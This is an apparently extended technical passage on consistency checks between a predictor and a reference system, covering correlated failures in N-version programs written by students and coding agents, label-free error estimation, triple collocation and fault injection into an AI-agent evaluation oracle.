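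Wrong labels may also explain part of the 0.56 correlation. If a label is wrong, three models that all choose the better answer will appear to share an error. With a measured error rate of 8%, wrong labels on 5% of the questions would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.56 even if the models' real errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation between small models, but those models are wrong on about a third of the questions, so a few bad labels change their correlation much less. To check the labels for the leading models, someone would have to reread the questions that all three apparently got wrong. If those labels are wrong, a second leading model is a better check than the table suggests.

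## Which faults the check catches and which it misses

A consistency check measures how much a fault makes the predictor and the reference disagree, not how serious the fault is. A trivial fault that affects only the predictor may set off hundreds of alarms, but a dangerous one sets off none if it changes both outputs in the same way. To predict what a check will catch, a team therefore has to work out where each kind of fault enters and whether it also affects the reference.

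### Faults that usually raise an alarm

A sensor fault usually raises an alarm if the reference uses a different sensor. Mud on a camera lens can hide a cyclist from a camera detector, but a lidar on the roof still records echoes from the bicycle. Aircraft designers apply the same idea when they install instruments that estimate speed or altitude using different physical principles. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this functional diversity.

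The check catches mistakes in preparing the data if the predictor and the reference use separate code to prepare it. Suppose a heart recorder stores 250 measurements a second, but the predictor's code is set for 500. Every recording then seems to last half its real length, and a normal rate of 70 beats a minute becomes 140. A reference with its own, correct code will report 70. The fault affects every recording, so alarms will be frequent and someone should find the cause quickly. If both use the same faulty code, both will report 140 and the check will pass.

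A predictor can also learn a misleading cue. Suppose most of the training recordings with an arrhythmia came from one clinic, where the recorders picked up mains hum. A neural network could learn to treat the hum as a sign of arrhythmia, and would then report arrhythmias in healthy patients wherever the hum occurs. A program that compares heartbeats with templates did not learn from those recordings, so it will often disagree with the network. A second network trained on the same recordings might well have learned the same cue, and would then make the same mistake.

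Finally, the check can catch a change in conditions that affects only one side of the comparison. If a car enters an unlit tunnel, a camera detector trained mostly on daylight pictures may start to miss vehicles. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. The alarms will cluster in tunnels and at night, so the team will have a good idea of what to add to the training data.

### Faults that usually raise no alarm

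Models trained on the same wrong labels can learn the same errors. Suppose the instructions for labeling a collection of street pictures told annotators to mark "people walking", so nobody marked people in wheelchairs. Two detectors trained on those pictures may both miss a wheelchair user. Testing them on more pictures from the collection would not reveal the fault, because wheelchair users are unmarked there too. A lidar clustering program would still report an obstacle, since it doesn't use the labels. Similarly, a mistake in a written specification will appear in both of two programs that follow it.

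Some inputs are hard for any system. A child almost completely hidden behind a parked van gives a camera only a few pixels and a lidar a few points, so both detectors may miss the child even if they share no parts, data or code.

The check can miss a mistake that comes from a component both sides share. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector use the same map to discard everything that is not on the road. If the map predates a new lane, both will discard a pedestrian standing in that lane. Similarly, if one clock times both the electrocardiogram and the pulse and runs 10% slow, both heart rates will be about 11% too high, and they will match.

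Errors smaller than the tolerance pass too. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310's wing slat and flap controls. Two different programs run on separate processors, and the system disconnects after a set delay if their outputs differ by more than a threshold. A fault that shifts one output by slightly less than the threshold can persist for a whole flight. In the earlier driving example, with a tolerance of 3.9 metres, a single comparison would catch only about 2% of 1.5-metre errors.

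The check also misses errors in any property that the reference does not measure. Suppose a patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, with an average heart rate of 80 beats a minute, and the predictor reports a normal rhythm at 80. A reference that only counts pulses will also report 80, so the check will miss the wrong diagnosis.

A team can design around several of these blind spots by comparing the regularity of the pulse as well as its rate, or by giving each detector its own map. Hard inputs are more difficult to address, because the same input can be hard for both systems even when they share nothing that an engineer could separate.

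### Why separately built systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much hard inputs matter. They imagined the population of programs that different teams might write for the same job. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail on it, which later writers call the difficulty of the input. Two programs drawn at random from this population represent the work of two teams that had no contact.

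1. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). The draws are separate, so the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x).
2. The chance that both fail on an input drawn at random is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.
3. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance.

The result is

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

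The mean of θ is the average failure rate of a single program, so the first term is what independent failures would give. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. This is the covariance formula from the section on simpler models when the same inputs are hard for both systems.

In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 heart strips are easy and 1,000 are hard. The predictor and the reference each have a 1% chance of failing on an easy strip and a 31% chance on a hard one.

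| | Easy strips | Hard strips | All strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strips | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a given system fails | 1% | 31% | 4% on average |
| Expected failures of the predictor | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Expected failures of both | 0.9 | 96.1 | 97 |

The mean failure rate is 0.04, and its square is 0.0016. The variance is 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.04)² + 0.1 × (0.31 − 0.04)² = 0.0081. Adding the squared mean and the variance gives 0.0097, or 97 strips in 10,000. The check misses all 97, so its recall is 76%. If failures were independent, it would miss only 16, and its recall would be 96%.

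This can happen without any contact between the teams. When the predictor fails on a strip, the reference's chance of failing on it rises from 4% to 24%, because the strip is probably a hard one (310 of the predictor's 400 failures are on hard strips).

Failures are independent in this model only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. The average difficulty does not matter. Two systems that each fail on 31% of strips of every kind would fail independently, but two systems that rarely fail would not if their failures all fell on the same few inputs. The assumption of independence can therefore be less accurate for better systems. In a made-up example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of the inputs never make any program fail. The average program fails on 0.58% of inputs, so two programs that failed independently would both fail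 on about 0.003%. In the example, both fail on 0.37%, 110 times as often.

Adding references helps less than it would if failures were independent. In the heart example, a second reference from the same population would reduce the strips on which all the systems fail from 97 to 30, and raise the recall from 76% to 93%. With independent failures, two references would leave less than one such strip. Eckhardt and Lee made a similar calculation for programs that vote, using a distribution of difficulty they considered reasonable and an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. They needed 17 programs to get the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, when five would have been enough if failures were independent. On any input where more than half of the population fails, adding voters makes the vote more likely to fail.

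The formula gives an average over all the pairs one might draw, and a particular pair can do much better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs might never fail on the same input, even though the average pair does. The formula can't identify such a pair, and it is hard to use for prediction at all because, as Littlewood and colleagues note, estimating the difficulty of even one input would take many separately written programs. That is less of an obstacle with language models, since dozens already exist. Tieman and Markou did something similar, using 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was.

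### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both systems come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each system come from its own population, with its own development method. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for the other. They found that different methods make joint failures less likely, and that in theory two systems can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

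In the heart example, suppose the predictor still has a 31% chance of failing on its 1,000 hard strips and a 1% chance on the rest. The reference has the same two rates, but its 1,000 hard strips are different ones. The expected number of joint failures is 3.1 in the predictor's hard group, 3.1 in the reference's hard group and 0.8 among the other 8,000 strips. The total is 7, compared with 16 for independent failures and 97 when the same strips are hard for both. The check's recall rises to 98%, although neither system has become more accurate.

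This is the best argument for choosing a reference that works in a different way, or from a different recording, over one that another team has built in the same way. Different development methods do not guarantee that different inputs will be hard, though. Two teams can use different programming languages and still find the same piece of geometry confusing. (The argument about a possibly perfect reference avoids the problem altogether, because it does not multiply two ordinary failure rates.)

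### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as supporters of N-version programming had assumed. They gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, who could not discuss the work with each other. The 27 resulting programs had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each test required 241 yes-or-no results, most of them intermediate steps. Before the experiment, each program passed 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same common faults everywhere. The experimenters then ran all the programs on one million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in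 an earlier project. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results differed.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher.

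The overlap in failures varies greatly between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program, which failed on 936 tests in all, failed on all 323 of those. If the failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 tests. Another Irvine program failed on 260 tests, and none of the nine Virginia programs failed on any of them. Someone checking the Virginia program with 323 failures could have picked either Irvine program as the reference. Both came from the same university, specification and acceptance procedure, so nothing about their development would have shown which was the better choice.

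The faults include both kinds described above. One program passed the wrong coordinate to a function, y[i] instead of y[j], and failed 1,297 times as a result. Comparing it with almost any other program should expose a mistake like that. Other mistakes occurred in several programs. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, but the angle may be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding.

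Knight and Leveson attributed both of these shared mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

The experiment's main critics, the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. They also cited a later NASA study of 20 programs written by students at four universities, which also found that failures were not independent. They noted that many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated, and that some were in completely different parts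 of the programs. Comparing the code of two systems, or lists of their known bugs, is therefore a poor way to find out whether they fail together.

Using several programs still helped. The average program failed on 0.07% of the tests, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly 0.0001%. Reliability also varied widely, and according to Littlewood and colleagues, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

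### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and went on to one million random tests.

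| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independent programs would have. Nearly all of these failures were on one group of 419 tests, which programs in all three languages failed. Ron and colleagues also compared 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and that both failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests. Changing the agent system did not prevent this overlap either.

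The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) are almost in a line. A circle with a radius of 1 and its centre at (1, 0) contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5. If the permitted radius is 2, the correct output is yes, but a program with this mistake outputs no.

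A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which let programmers measure an angle in either of two ways. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results when a program compares the numbers with limited precision, as the specification required. Some programs therefore differed from the reference implementation in very close cases, though it is hard to call this a mistake. A consistency check would raise an alarm here too, and the fault would lie in the specification.

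Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents.

Voting does reduce failures, but one program accounts for much of the improvement. Its 10,469 failures are more than half of the total, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Without it, the mean for a single program would be 173 failures, much closer to the 131 for a vote. Voting could not remove the shared mistake. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests, so any group with two or more of those 18 fails on all 419. If one of the 18 were the predictor and the reference were chosen at random from the other 47 programs, there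 would be a 36% chance that both failed on those tests.

None of the 11 programs that OpenAI's Codex agent contributed to the tests ever failed. Any one of them would have been at least as good as a vote, but a team without a correct reference implementation would not have known that.

The result might be peculiar to one geometry-heavy specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, from programs that twelve older language models wrote for 224 contest problems. All the programs included had passed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did. A vote of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures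 would have brought, and only 27% if all three came from the same model. Choosing different models mattered much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

### What programs can show about trained predictors

These experiments tested programs, whose faults can come from a programmer's misunderstanding, as with the student who forgot that an angle could be 180 degrees. A trained predictor can also get faults from its training data, as when a detector misses wheelchair users because its labels were incomplete. A list of common programming mistakes is therefore of little use for predicting what a neural network will get wrong.

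Eckhardt and Lee's formula also applies to trained models, because it does not depend on how the systems work. It requires only that each input has some chance of making a system fail, that this chance varies between inputs, and that the choice of one system does not influence the choice of the other. If anything, the last condition is less realistic for trained models. Two networks trained on the same flawed data are not chosen independently from all the networks that teams might have trained, so they may share more errors than the formula gives for that population.

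The ratios of ten and 3.7 in the two experiments are a poor guide to what to expect from a pair of heart monitors, because the largest possible ratio depends on how often each one fails. Two programs that each fail on one test in 1,000 can fail together up to 1,000 times as often as independence would predict. If a predictor is wrong on 2% of cases and a reference on 10%, independent errors would coincide on 0.2% of cases. The two can be wrong together on at most 2% of cases, so the ratio can't exceed ten.

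Experiments on trained models give more direct evidence. The errors of language models are often correlated, as the previous section described. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several simpler models on the same California house-price data, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated. The correlation was strongest between models that work in similar ways, such as two methods that combine many decision trees. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, two convolutional networks made similar errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other models. Leaving one input variable out of a model made little difference if the most informative variables remained.

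These results support choosing a reference that works differently from the predictor. But the experiment does not show how much separate data would help, because all the models in each comparison learned from the same data. Li and colleagues also used small training sets and did not try to make the models accurate, so the correlations may differ for models in real use. Some of the correlation for house prices is unavoidable, because if a house sold for far more than usual for reasons that are not in the data, every model will underestimate its price.

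Shared errors are easier to count in trained predictors than in critical software, which rarely fails. A predictor that is wrong on 2% of cases makes enough errors for a team with labels to count how many the reference shares. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would coincide about once in ten billion hours. Even if they coincided a thousand times as often, once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. The paper argues that for extremely reliable systems, experiments can show that an assumption of independence is wrong but can never confirm it.

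### Shared errors and the number of alarms

Without labels, shared errors are very hard to notice. In the example from the section on thresholds, the predictor was wrong on 2% of 100,000 cases and the reference on 10%, with independent errors. The check raised 11,600 alarms, of which 1,800 were real. A second case keeps both error rates the same, but the reference shares half of the predictor's errors.

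- The predictor still makes 2,000 errors. The reference is wrong on 1,000 of those cases too, which leaves 1,000 real alarms.
- The reference still makes 10,000 errors. As 1,000 of them coincide with the predictor's, the other 9,000 cause false alarms.

The total is 10,000 alarms. Recall has fallen from 90% to 50%, but the number of alarms has fallen by only 14%. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of sharing.

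| Shared errors | Alarms | Real alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (independent) | 11,600 | 1,800 | 15.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 8,800 | 400 | 4.5% | 20% |
| 2,000 (all of the predictor's errors) | 8,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each additional shared error removes two alarms, one real and one false. Most alarms come from the reference's mistakes, so the total changes slowly. Even a check that catches nothing raises 8,000 alarms, and an operator seeing them might easily assume the check is working.

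When half of the errors are shared, a reviewer who checks the alarms still finds predictor errors five times as fast as one who checks a random sample. But the predictor's error rate among cases that raise no alarm is 1.1%, compared with 0.23% when the errors are independent.

A fall in the number of alarms can also have a harmless cause. Suppose a team replaces its reference and alarms drop from 11,600 to 10,000. The new reference may be wrong on 8.3% of cases instead of 10%, with errors still independent of the predictor's, in which case recall has risen slightly, to 92%. Or it may be a network trained on the predictor's own data that is no more accurate than the old reference and shares half of the predictor's errors, in which case recall has fallen to 50%. A team that looked only at the number of alarms would probably conclude in both cases that the new reference was an improvement.

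## Estimating what the check catches without a full set of labels

A check misses the errors that the predictor and the reference share, so its recall depends on how many they share, which is hard to estimate from the number of alarms. With more than two sources, a team can sometimes calculate the error rates without labels from how often each pair disagrees. This method assumes some independence between the sources' errors, and that assumption often fails. A team can also label a small sample of the cases that raised no alarm, or plant known faults and count how many the check catches.

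### What one disagreement rate can reveal

For a yes-or-no output, let a be the predictor's error rate, b the reference's error rate, and c the share of cases on which both are wrong. The predictor alone is wrong on a − c of the cases and the reference alone on b − c. The outputs differ on exactly these cases, so the disagreement rate is

d = a + b − 2c.

In the example with 10,000 heart strips, the two systems disagree on 2% + 6% − 2 × 0.8% = 6.4% of strips, which produces 640 alarms. We can't work out those three rates from the 6.4% alone. Two systems that were each wrong on 20% of strips, and both wrong on 16.8%, would also disagree on 6.4%, but the check's recall would be 16% instead of 60%.

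It helps to know b, perhaps from an earlier test of the reference. The shared error rate c can't be negative or exceed a or b, so the predictor's error rate a must lie between |d − b| and d + b. With d at 6.4% and b at 6%, that range is 0.4% to 12.4%, which is too wide to be much use.

The same two numbers can still be used to tell whether the check catches more than half of the predictor's errors. Rearranging the identity gives d − b = a − 2c, which is positive only if fewer than half of the predictor's errors are shared. So the check catches more than half of them if the two systems disagree more often than the reference is wrong. In the heart example, the disagreement rate of 6.4% is higher than the reference's error rate of 6%, and the recall is above half. But the margin is small. If the reference were wrong on 6.5% of the current strips, the recall would be just under half, so b has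 to come from very similar inputs.

When there are more than two possible answers, both systems can be wrong and still disagree. The disagreement rate is then a + b − c − m, where m is the share of cases where both give the same wrong answer, and the recall is 1 − m/a.

Some researchers use the disagreement rate to estimate the predictor's error rate. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021) cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that this can work for neural networks. By the identity, d equals a only if b = 2c, meaning the predictor shares exactly half of the reference's errors. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives the same condition and illustrates it with four inputs. Each of two models gets two inputs wrong, and one of those inputs is the same for both, so each model is right on half the inputs and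 the two agree on half.

The share of the predictor's errors that the reference also makes need not be half. In the heart example, the disagreement rate is more than three times the predictor's error rate. If the reference were a copy of the predictor, the two would never disagree, however often both were wrong.

### Three sources with independent errors

If the errors of two systems are independent, c is simply a × b, and the identity becomes

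1 − 2d = (1 − 2a) × (1 − 2b).

Each system contributes one factor, so three systems give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose programs X, Y and Z classify the same strips. X and Y disagree on 14% of them, X and Z on 23%, and Y and Z on 26%. The left-hand sides are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the factors for Y and Z and leaves the square of X's factor:

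0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81.

X's factor is therefore 0.9, and its error rate is 5%. The same steps give 10% for Y and 20% for Z. (The square root could also be −0.9, for an error rate of 95%. The disagreements would be identical if every right answer were wrong and every wrong one right, so the method has to assume that the programs do better than chance.)

With 1,000 unlabelled strips, the estimate for X has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Labelling the same strips would reduce that to 0.7, so the unlabelled strips are surprisingly informative if the assumption holds.

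Now suppose that X and Y are both wrong on 3% of strips, instead of the 0.5% that independence would give, and that nothing changes for Z. X and Y still have error rates of 5% and 10%, but they now disagree on only 9% of strips.

| Program | True error rate | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if X and Y share 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Y | 10% | 10% | 7.3% |
| Z | 20% | 20% | 21.9% |

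The calculation treats the extra agreement between X and Y as a sign that both are accurate, and attributes more of the disagreement to Z. A team that used Y to check X would conclude that the check's recall was 93%, when it was really 40%. They couldn't detect the error from the results, because three equations with three unknowns fit perfectly here too, and adding more strips would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

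A fourth program, W, provides a partial test of independence. Suppose it has a 15% error rate and its errors are independent of the others'. Four programs can be split into two pairs in three ways. If all errors are independent, multiplying the left-hand sides for the two pairs gives the same result for every split, because the product always contains all four factors. When X and Y share 3%, the split into XY and ZW gives 0.344 and the other two give 0.302. This shows that either X and Y share errors or Z and W do, but not which. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) bases its method on a similar product pattern in the covariances between classifiers.

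Even this test fails if all the programs make the same mistakes. Suppose all four are wrong together on 3% of strips and their other errors are independent. The three products then almost match, but the estimate for X is about three points too low. Adding more programs that make the same mistakes would not help.

#### When errors depend on the true answer

Errors can also be dependent overall because one kind of case is harder than the other. If the hard strips in the previous section's example were the ones with an arrhythmia, two programs would fail together about six times as often as independence predicts, even if their errors were independent within each group.

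Three programs can still be enough if the team uses the frequency of each combination of their outputs. Three yes-or-no outputs have eight possible combinations, which give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the three programs' error rates on strips with an arrhythmia, their three error rates on normal strips, and the share of strips with an arrhythmia.

Another approach uses two programs and two groups of patients, one with more arrhythmias than the other. Each group gives three independent frequencies, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns, which are the programs' four error rates and the share of arrhythmias in each group. This idea comes from the Hui–Walter method in epidemiology, which *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies to classifiers. But each program's error rates must be the same in both groups, which may not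 be true if one hospital's patients have more obvious arrhythmias.

### Tests on text, brain scans and digits

An early result bounded the error with only two sources. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, considered two rules that classify a phrase, for example as a person, an organisation or a place. One rule uses the phrase itself and the other uses the words around it. They assumed that the two kinds of evidence are independent once the true class is known. Take the phrases that the second rule labels "person", and let q be the share that the first rule labels differently. With plenty of data, the first rule's error rate on real people is at most

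q / (1 − 2q),

or 5.6% if q is 5%. The bound can't exclude the possibility that both rules have swapped the names of two classes. It also requires q to be below one half for every label. A heart program that looks for a rare arrhythmia could easily fail that condition, because most of its detections may be false. The three researchers acknowledged that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

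The three-source formula above appears in Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. They tested it on classifiers from NELL, a system that learns to sort noun phrases from the web into categories such as rivers and birds. The classifiers used different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs that appear with it. NELL's designers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent but had not succeeded. On average, the rate at which two classifiers were wrong together differed from the rate expected if their errors were independent by about eight times that expected rate. The formula also produced some impossible error rates, outside the range from 0 to 50%.

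They then tried a method that does not require independence. Many combinations of individual and shared error rates fit the observed agreement, so the method picks the one closest to independence. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error rates of individual classifiers.

| Task | Classifiers | Method | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases | 3 | Errors assumed independent | 2.8 |
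| Noun phrases | 4 | As close to independent as possible | 0.5 |
| Brain scans | 4 | As close to independent as possible | 11.0 |
| Brain scans | 8 | As close to independent as possible | 4.4 |

The improvement on noun phrases is impressive, although some of it may come from the fourth classifier. Even a gap of 2.8 points is large for categories such as birds, where the true error rates were below 10%. In the second task, the classifiers used a recording of brain activity to decide which of two story passages a person was reading. With four classifiers, a typical estimate was wrong by 11 points on a scale that only runs from 0 to 50. The preference for independence is just a way to choose among solutions, so it offers no protection when the sources share many errors. However, the method ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 noun-phrase categories, which may be enough for a team that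 only has to choose between references.

A later version by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, adds logical constraints between classes. If a classifier puts one phrase in two mutually exclusive classes, at least one of those outputs is wrong, even if no other classifier disagrees. On four datasets, the estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy.

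Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended the three-source method to measures that include a model's confidence. They tested it on handwritten digits. To make the three sources independent given the digit, they built each image by taking every third pixel from each of three pictures of the same digit. The estimates stayed accurate when they dimmed parts of the test images to make them unlike the training images. So the method works when the sources are independent given the digit, but the test can't show how often this is true of real images. Steinhardt and Liang note that a class can contain several types, such as different ways to write a 4, and that this alone makes the sources' errors related. They left open how to estimate the error when the sources are partly dependent.

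### Triple collocation for measurements

Scientists who compare measurements use a similar method called triple collocation. It needs three measurements of the same quantity, such as the distance to a car. Each equals the true value plus a random error, and a program first removes each source's average. For sources S, A and R, the variance of S's error is

σ²(S) = average of (S − A) × (S − R).

The true value cancels in both brackets, which leaves (error of S − error of A) × (error of S − error of R). If the three errors are unrelated, all the products average to zero except the square of S's error. Swapping the letters gives the error variances of A and R.

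A shared error distorts the result in the same way as before. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar measure the distance to a car, and their errors have standard deviations of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8 metres. Suppose also that the camera's and lidar's errors share a component with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. That component cancels when the program subtracts the lidar's distance from the camera's. The estimated standard deviations are then 0.3 metres for the camera, 1.13 for the lidar and 0.89 for the radar, so the camera and lidar look more accurate than they are and the radar looks less accurate.

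#### Satellite winds

Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, used triple collocation to test a neural network that tracks clouds and moisture between satellite images. A geometric calculation with two satellites gives the height. They compared the resulting winds with those that the US weather agency NOAA produces by conventional tracking, and with weather balloon measurements. The table shows the estimated errors in metres per second.

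| Infrared wavelength | Comparisons | Learned system | NOAA's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 micrometres | 305 | 3.31 | 3.76 |
| 6.9 micrometres | 225 | 4.82 | 5.17 |
| 7.3 micrometres | 131 | 4.77 | 5.28 |
| 11.2 micrometres | 454 | 4.17 | 3.04 |

The learned system had the smaller error at the first three wavelengths, which mainly show water vapour. NOAA's system was clearly better at the fourth, where clouds have sharp edges that are easy to track.

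Both satellite systems track the same features in the same images, while a balloon measures the wind at one drifting point. Vandal and colleagues therefore expected the satellite systems to share some error, which would make both look too accurate. The balloons' estimated error of 3.7 to 4.9 metres per second supports this, because it is far more than their instruments should produce. Presumably the formula attributed the satellites' shared error to the balloons. They argue that the ranking of the two satellite systems is still valid, since a shared error lowers both estimated variances by the same amount.

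That argument covers only errors that the satellite systems share. The team had also trained the learned system on balloon measurements from other months, so it may have picked up some of the balloons' systematic errors. Sharing those errors would make the learned system look better and NOAA's look worse, which is a reason for caution about gaps of only 0.35 to 0.51 metres per second. The researchers did leave out ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, because it already includes both NOAA's winds and the balloon data.

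#### Soil moisture

It is easy to overlook this kind of overlap. Xie, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Global soil moisture data fusion by Triple Collocation Analysis*, used the method to combine satellite measurements of soil moisture, giving more weight to those with a smaller estimated error. Their version of the formula uses covariances, so the sources can have different scales:

σ²(1) = Q₁₁ − Q₁₂ × Q₁₃ / Q₂₃,

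where Q₁₁ is the variance of the first source and Q₁₂ is its covariance with the second. They first merged data from three satellite sensors, including ASCAT and SMOS. They then compared the merged data with two more products and assumed that the errors of all three were unrelated. But one of those products, from the European Space Agency, is itself a blend that includes ASCAT and SMOS. Any error from those sensors could appear in two of the three sources, and both would then get too much weight.

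The same thing could happen in a consistency check if the third source is a fused estimate that already contains the predictor's camera.

### Auditing the cases that raised no alarm

A more direct approach is to label a random sample of the cases on which the predictor and the reference agree. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among all the cases on which they agree is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. (If the rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) When a sample contains no errors, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases in it. This method doesn't require the predictor and the reference to be independent.

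Even a 1% error rate among agreeing cases can mean many missed errors, because these cases usually far outnumber the alarms. In the heart example, the systems agreed on 9,360 strips, so a 1% error rate would mean about 94 missed errors. Suppose reviewers have also gone through all 640 alarms and found 120 predictor errors. Even if they review 300 agreeing strips and find no errors, the check's recall might be as low as 120 out of 214, or 56%. To show that recall was at least 90%, they would need to review about 2,100 agreeing strips without finding an error, which would take 105 hours at three minutes a strip.

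This example has 80 missed errors, so a sample of 300 would contain two or three on average. If reviewers found three, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from 0.2% to 2.9%, which would put the recall between 31% and 86%. A small audit can show that a check is missing errors, but it gives only a rough idea of how many.

Reviewers can make the estimate more precise by sampling more heavily where shared errors are likely. Suppose 1,360 of the agreeing strips are noisy and contain 60 of the 80 missed errors, while the other 8,000 contain 20. Reviewing 150 strips from each group, 300 in total, would give about as precise an estimate as reviewing 470 drawn at random from all the agreeing strips. The team has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size, or the noisy strips will make the overall rate look much too high.

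The labels also have to be more accurate than the outputs they judge. If reviewers mislabel 1% of strips, 300 correct strips will produce about three apparent errors, as many as the real errors expected in the example's sample. A second reviewer can recheck the apparent errors, but that won't find real errors the first reviewer missed. It helps to give reviewers evidence that neither system had, such as more electrocardiogram leads. Mixing the agreeing strips with some of the alarms also helps, because reviewers who see only agreeing strips may guess that both systems said "normal" and look less carefully.

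### Planting known faults

A team can also deliberately introduce errors for which it knows the right answers. It adds a fault, runs the check and counts how often the check flags it, then runs the check without the fault to count false alarms. Software testers call this fault injection, or mutation testing when the fault is a small change to a program's code.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, applied the method to a test oracle for AI agents. The agents handle customer requests, such as changes to an order, by editing a database. The oracle runs a reference solution and passes the agent if both produce the same database and the agent's replies contain required text. Chen wrote eight checks to test whether the oracle was working. One scores an episode twice and requires the same verdict and the same database afterwards. Another checks that an agent that does nothing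 fails, and a third checks that the reference solution passes.

Chen then planted seven kinds of defect in the oracle, including one that makes it pass every agent, one that makes it ignore the database and one that makes it change the database without restoring it. Each kind had several variants, 21 in all, and Chen tried every variant on three sets of tasks, for 63 combinations. In six of these, probes showed no difference between the altered oracle and the correct one, so there might have been nothing to detect. The checks caught 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarms on the correct oracle.

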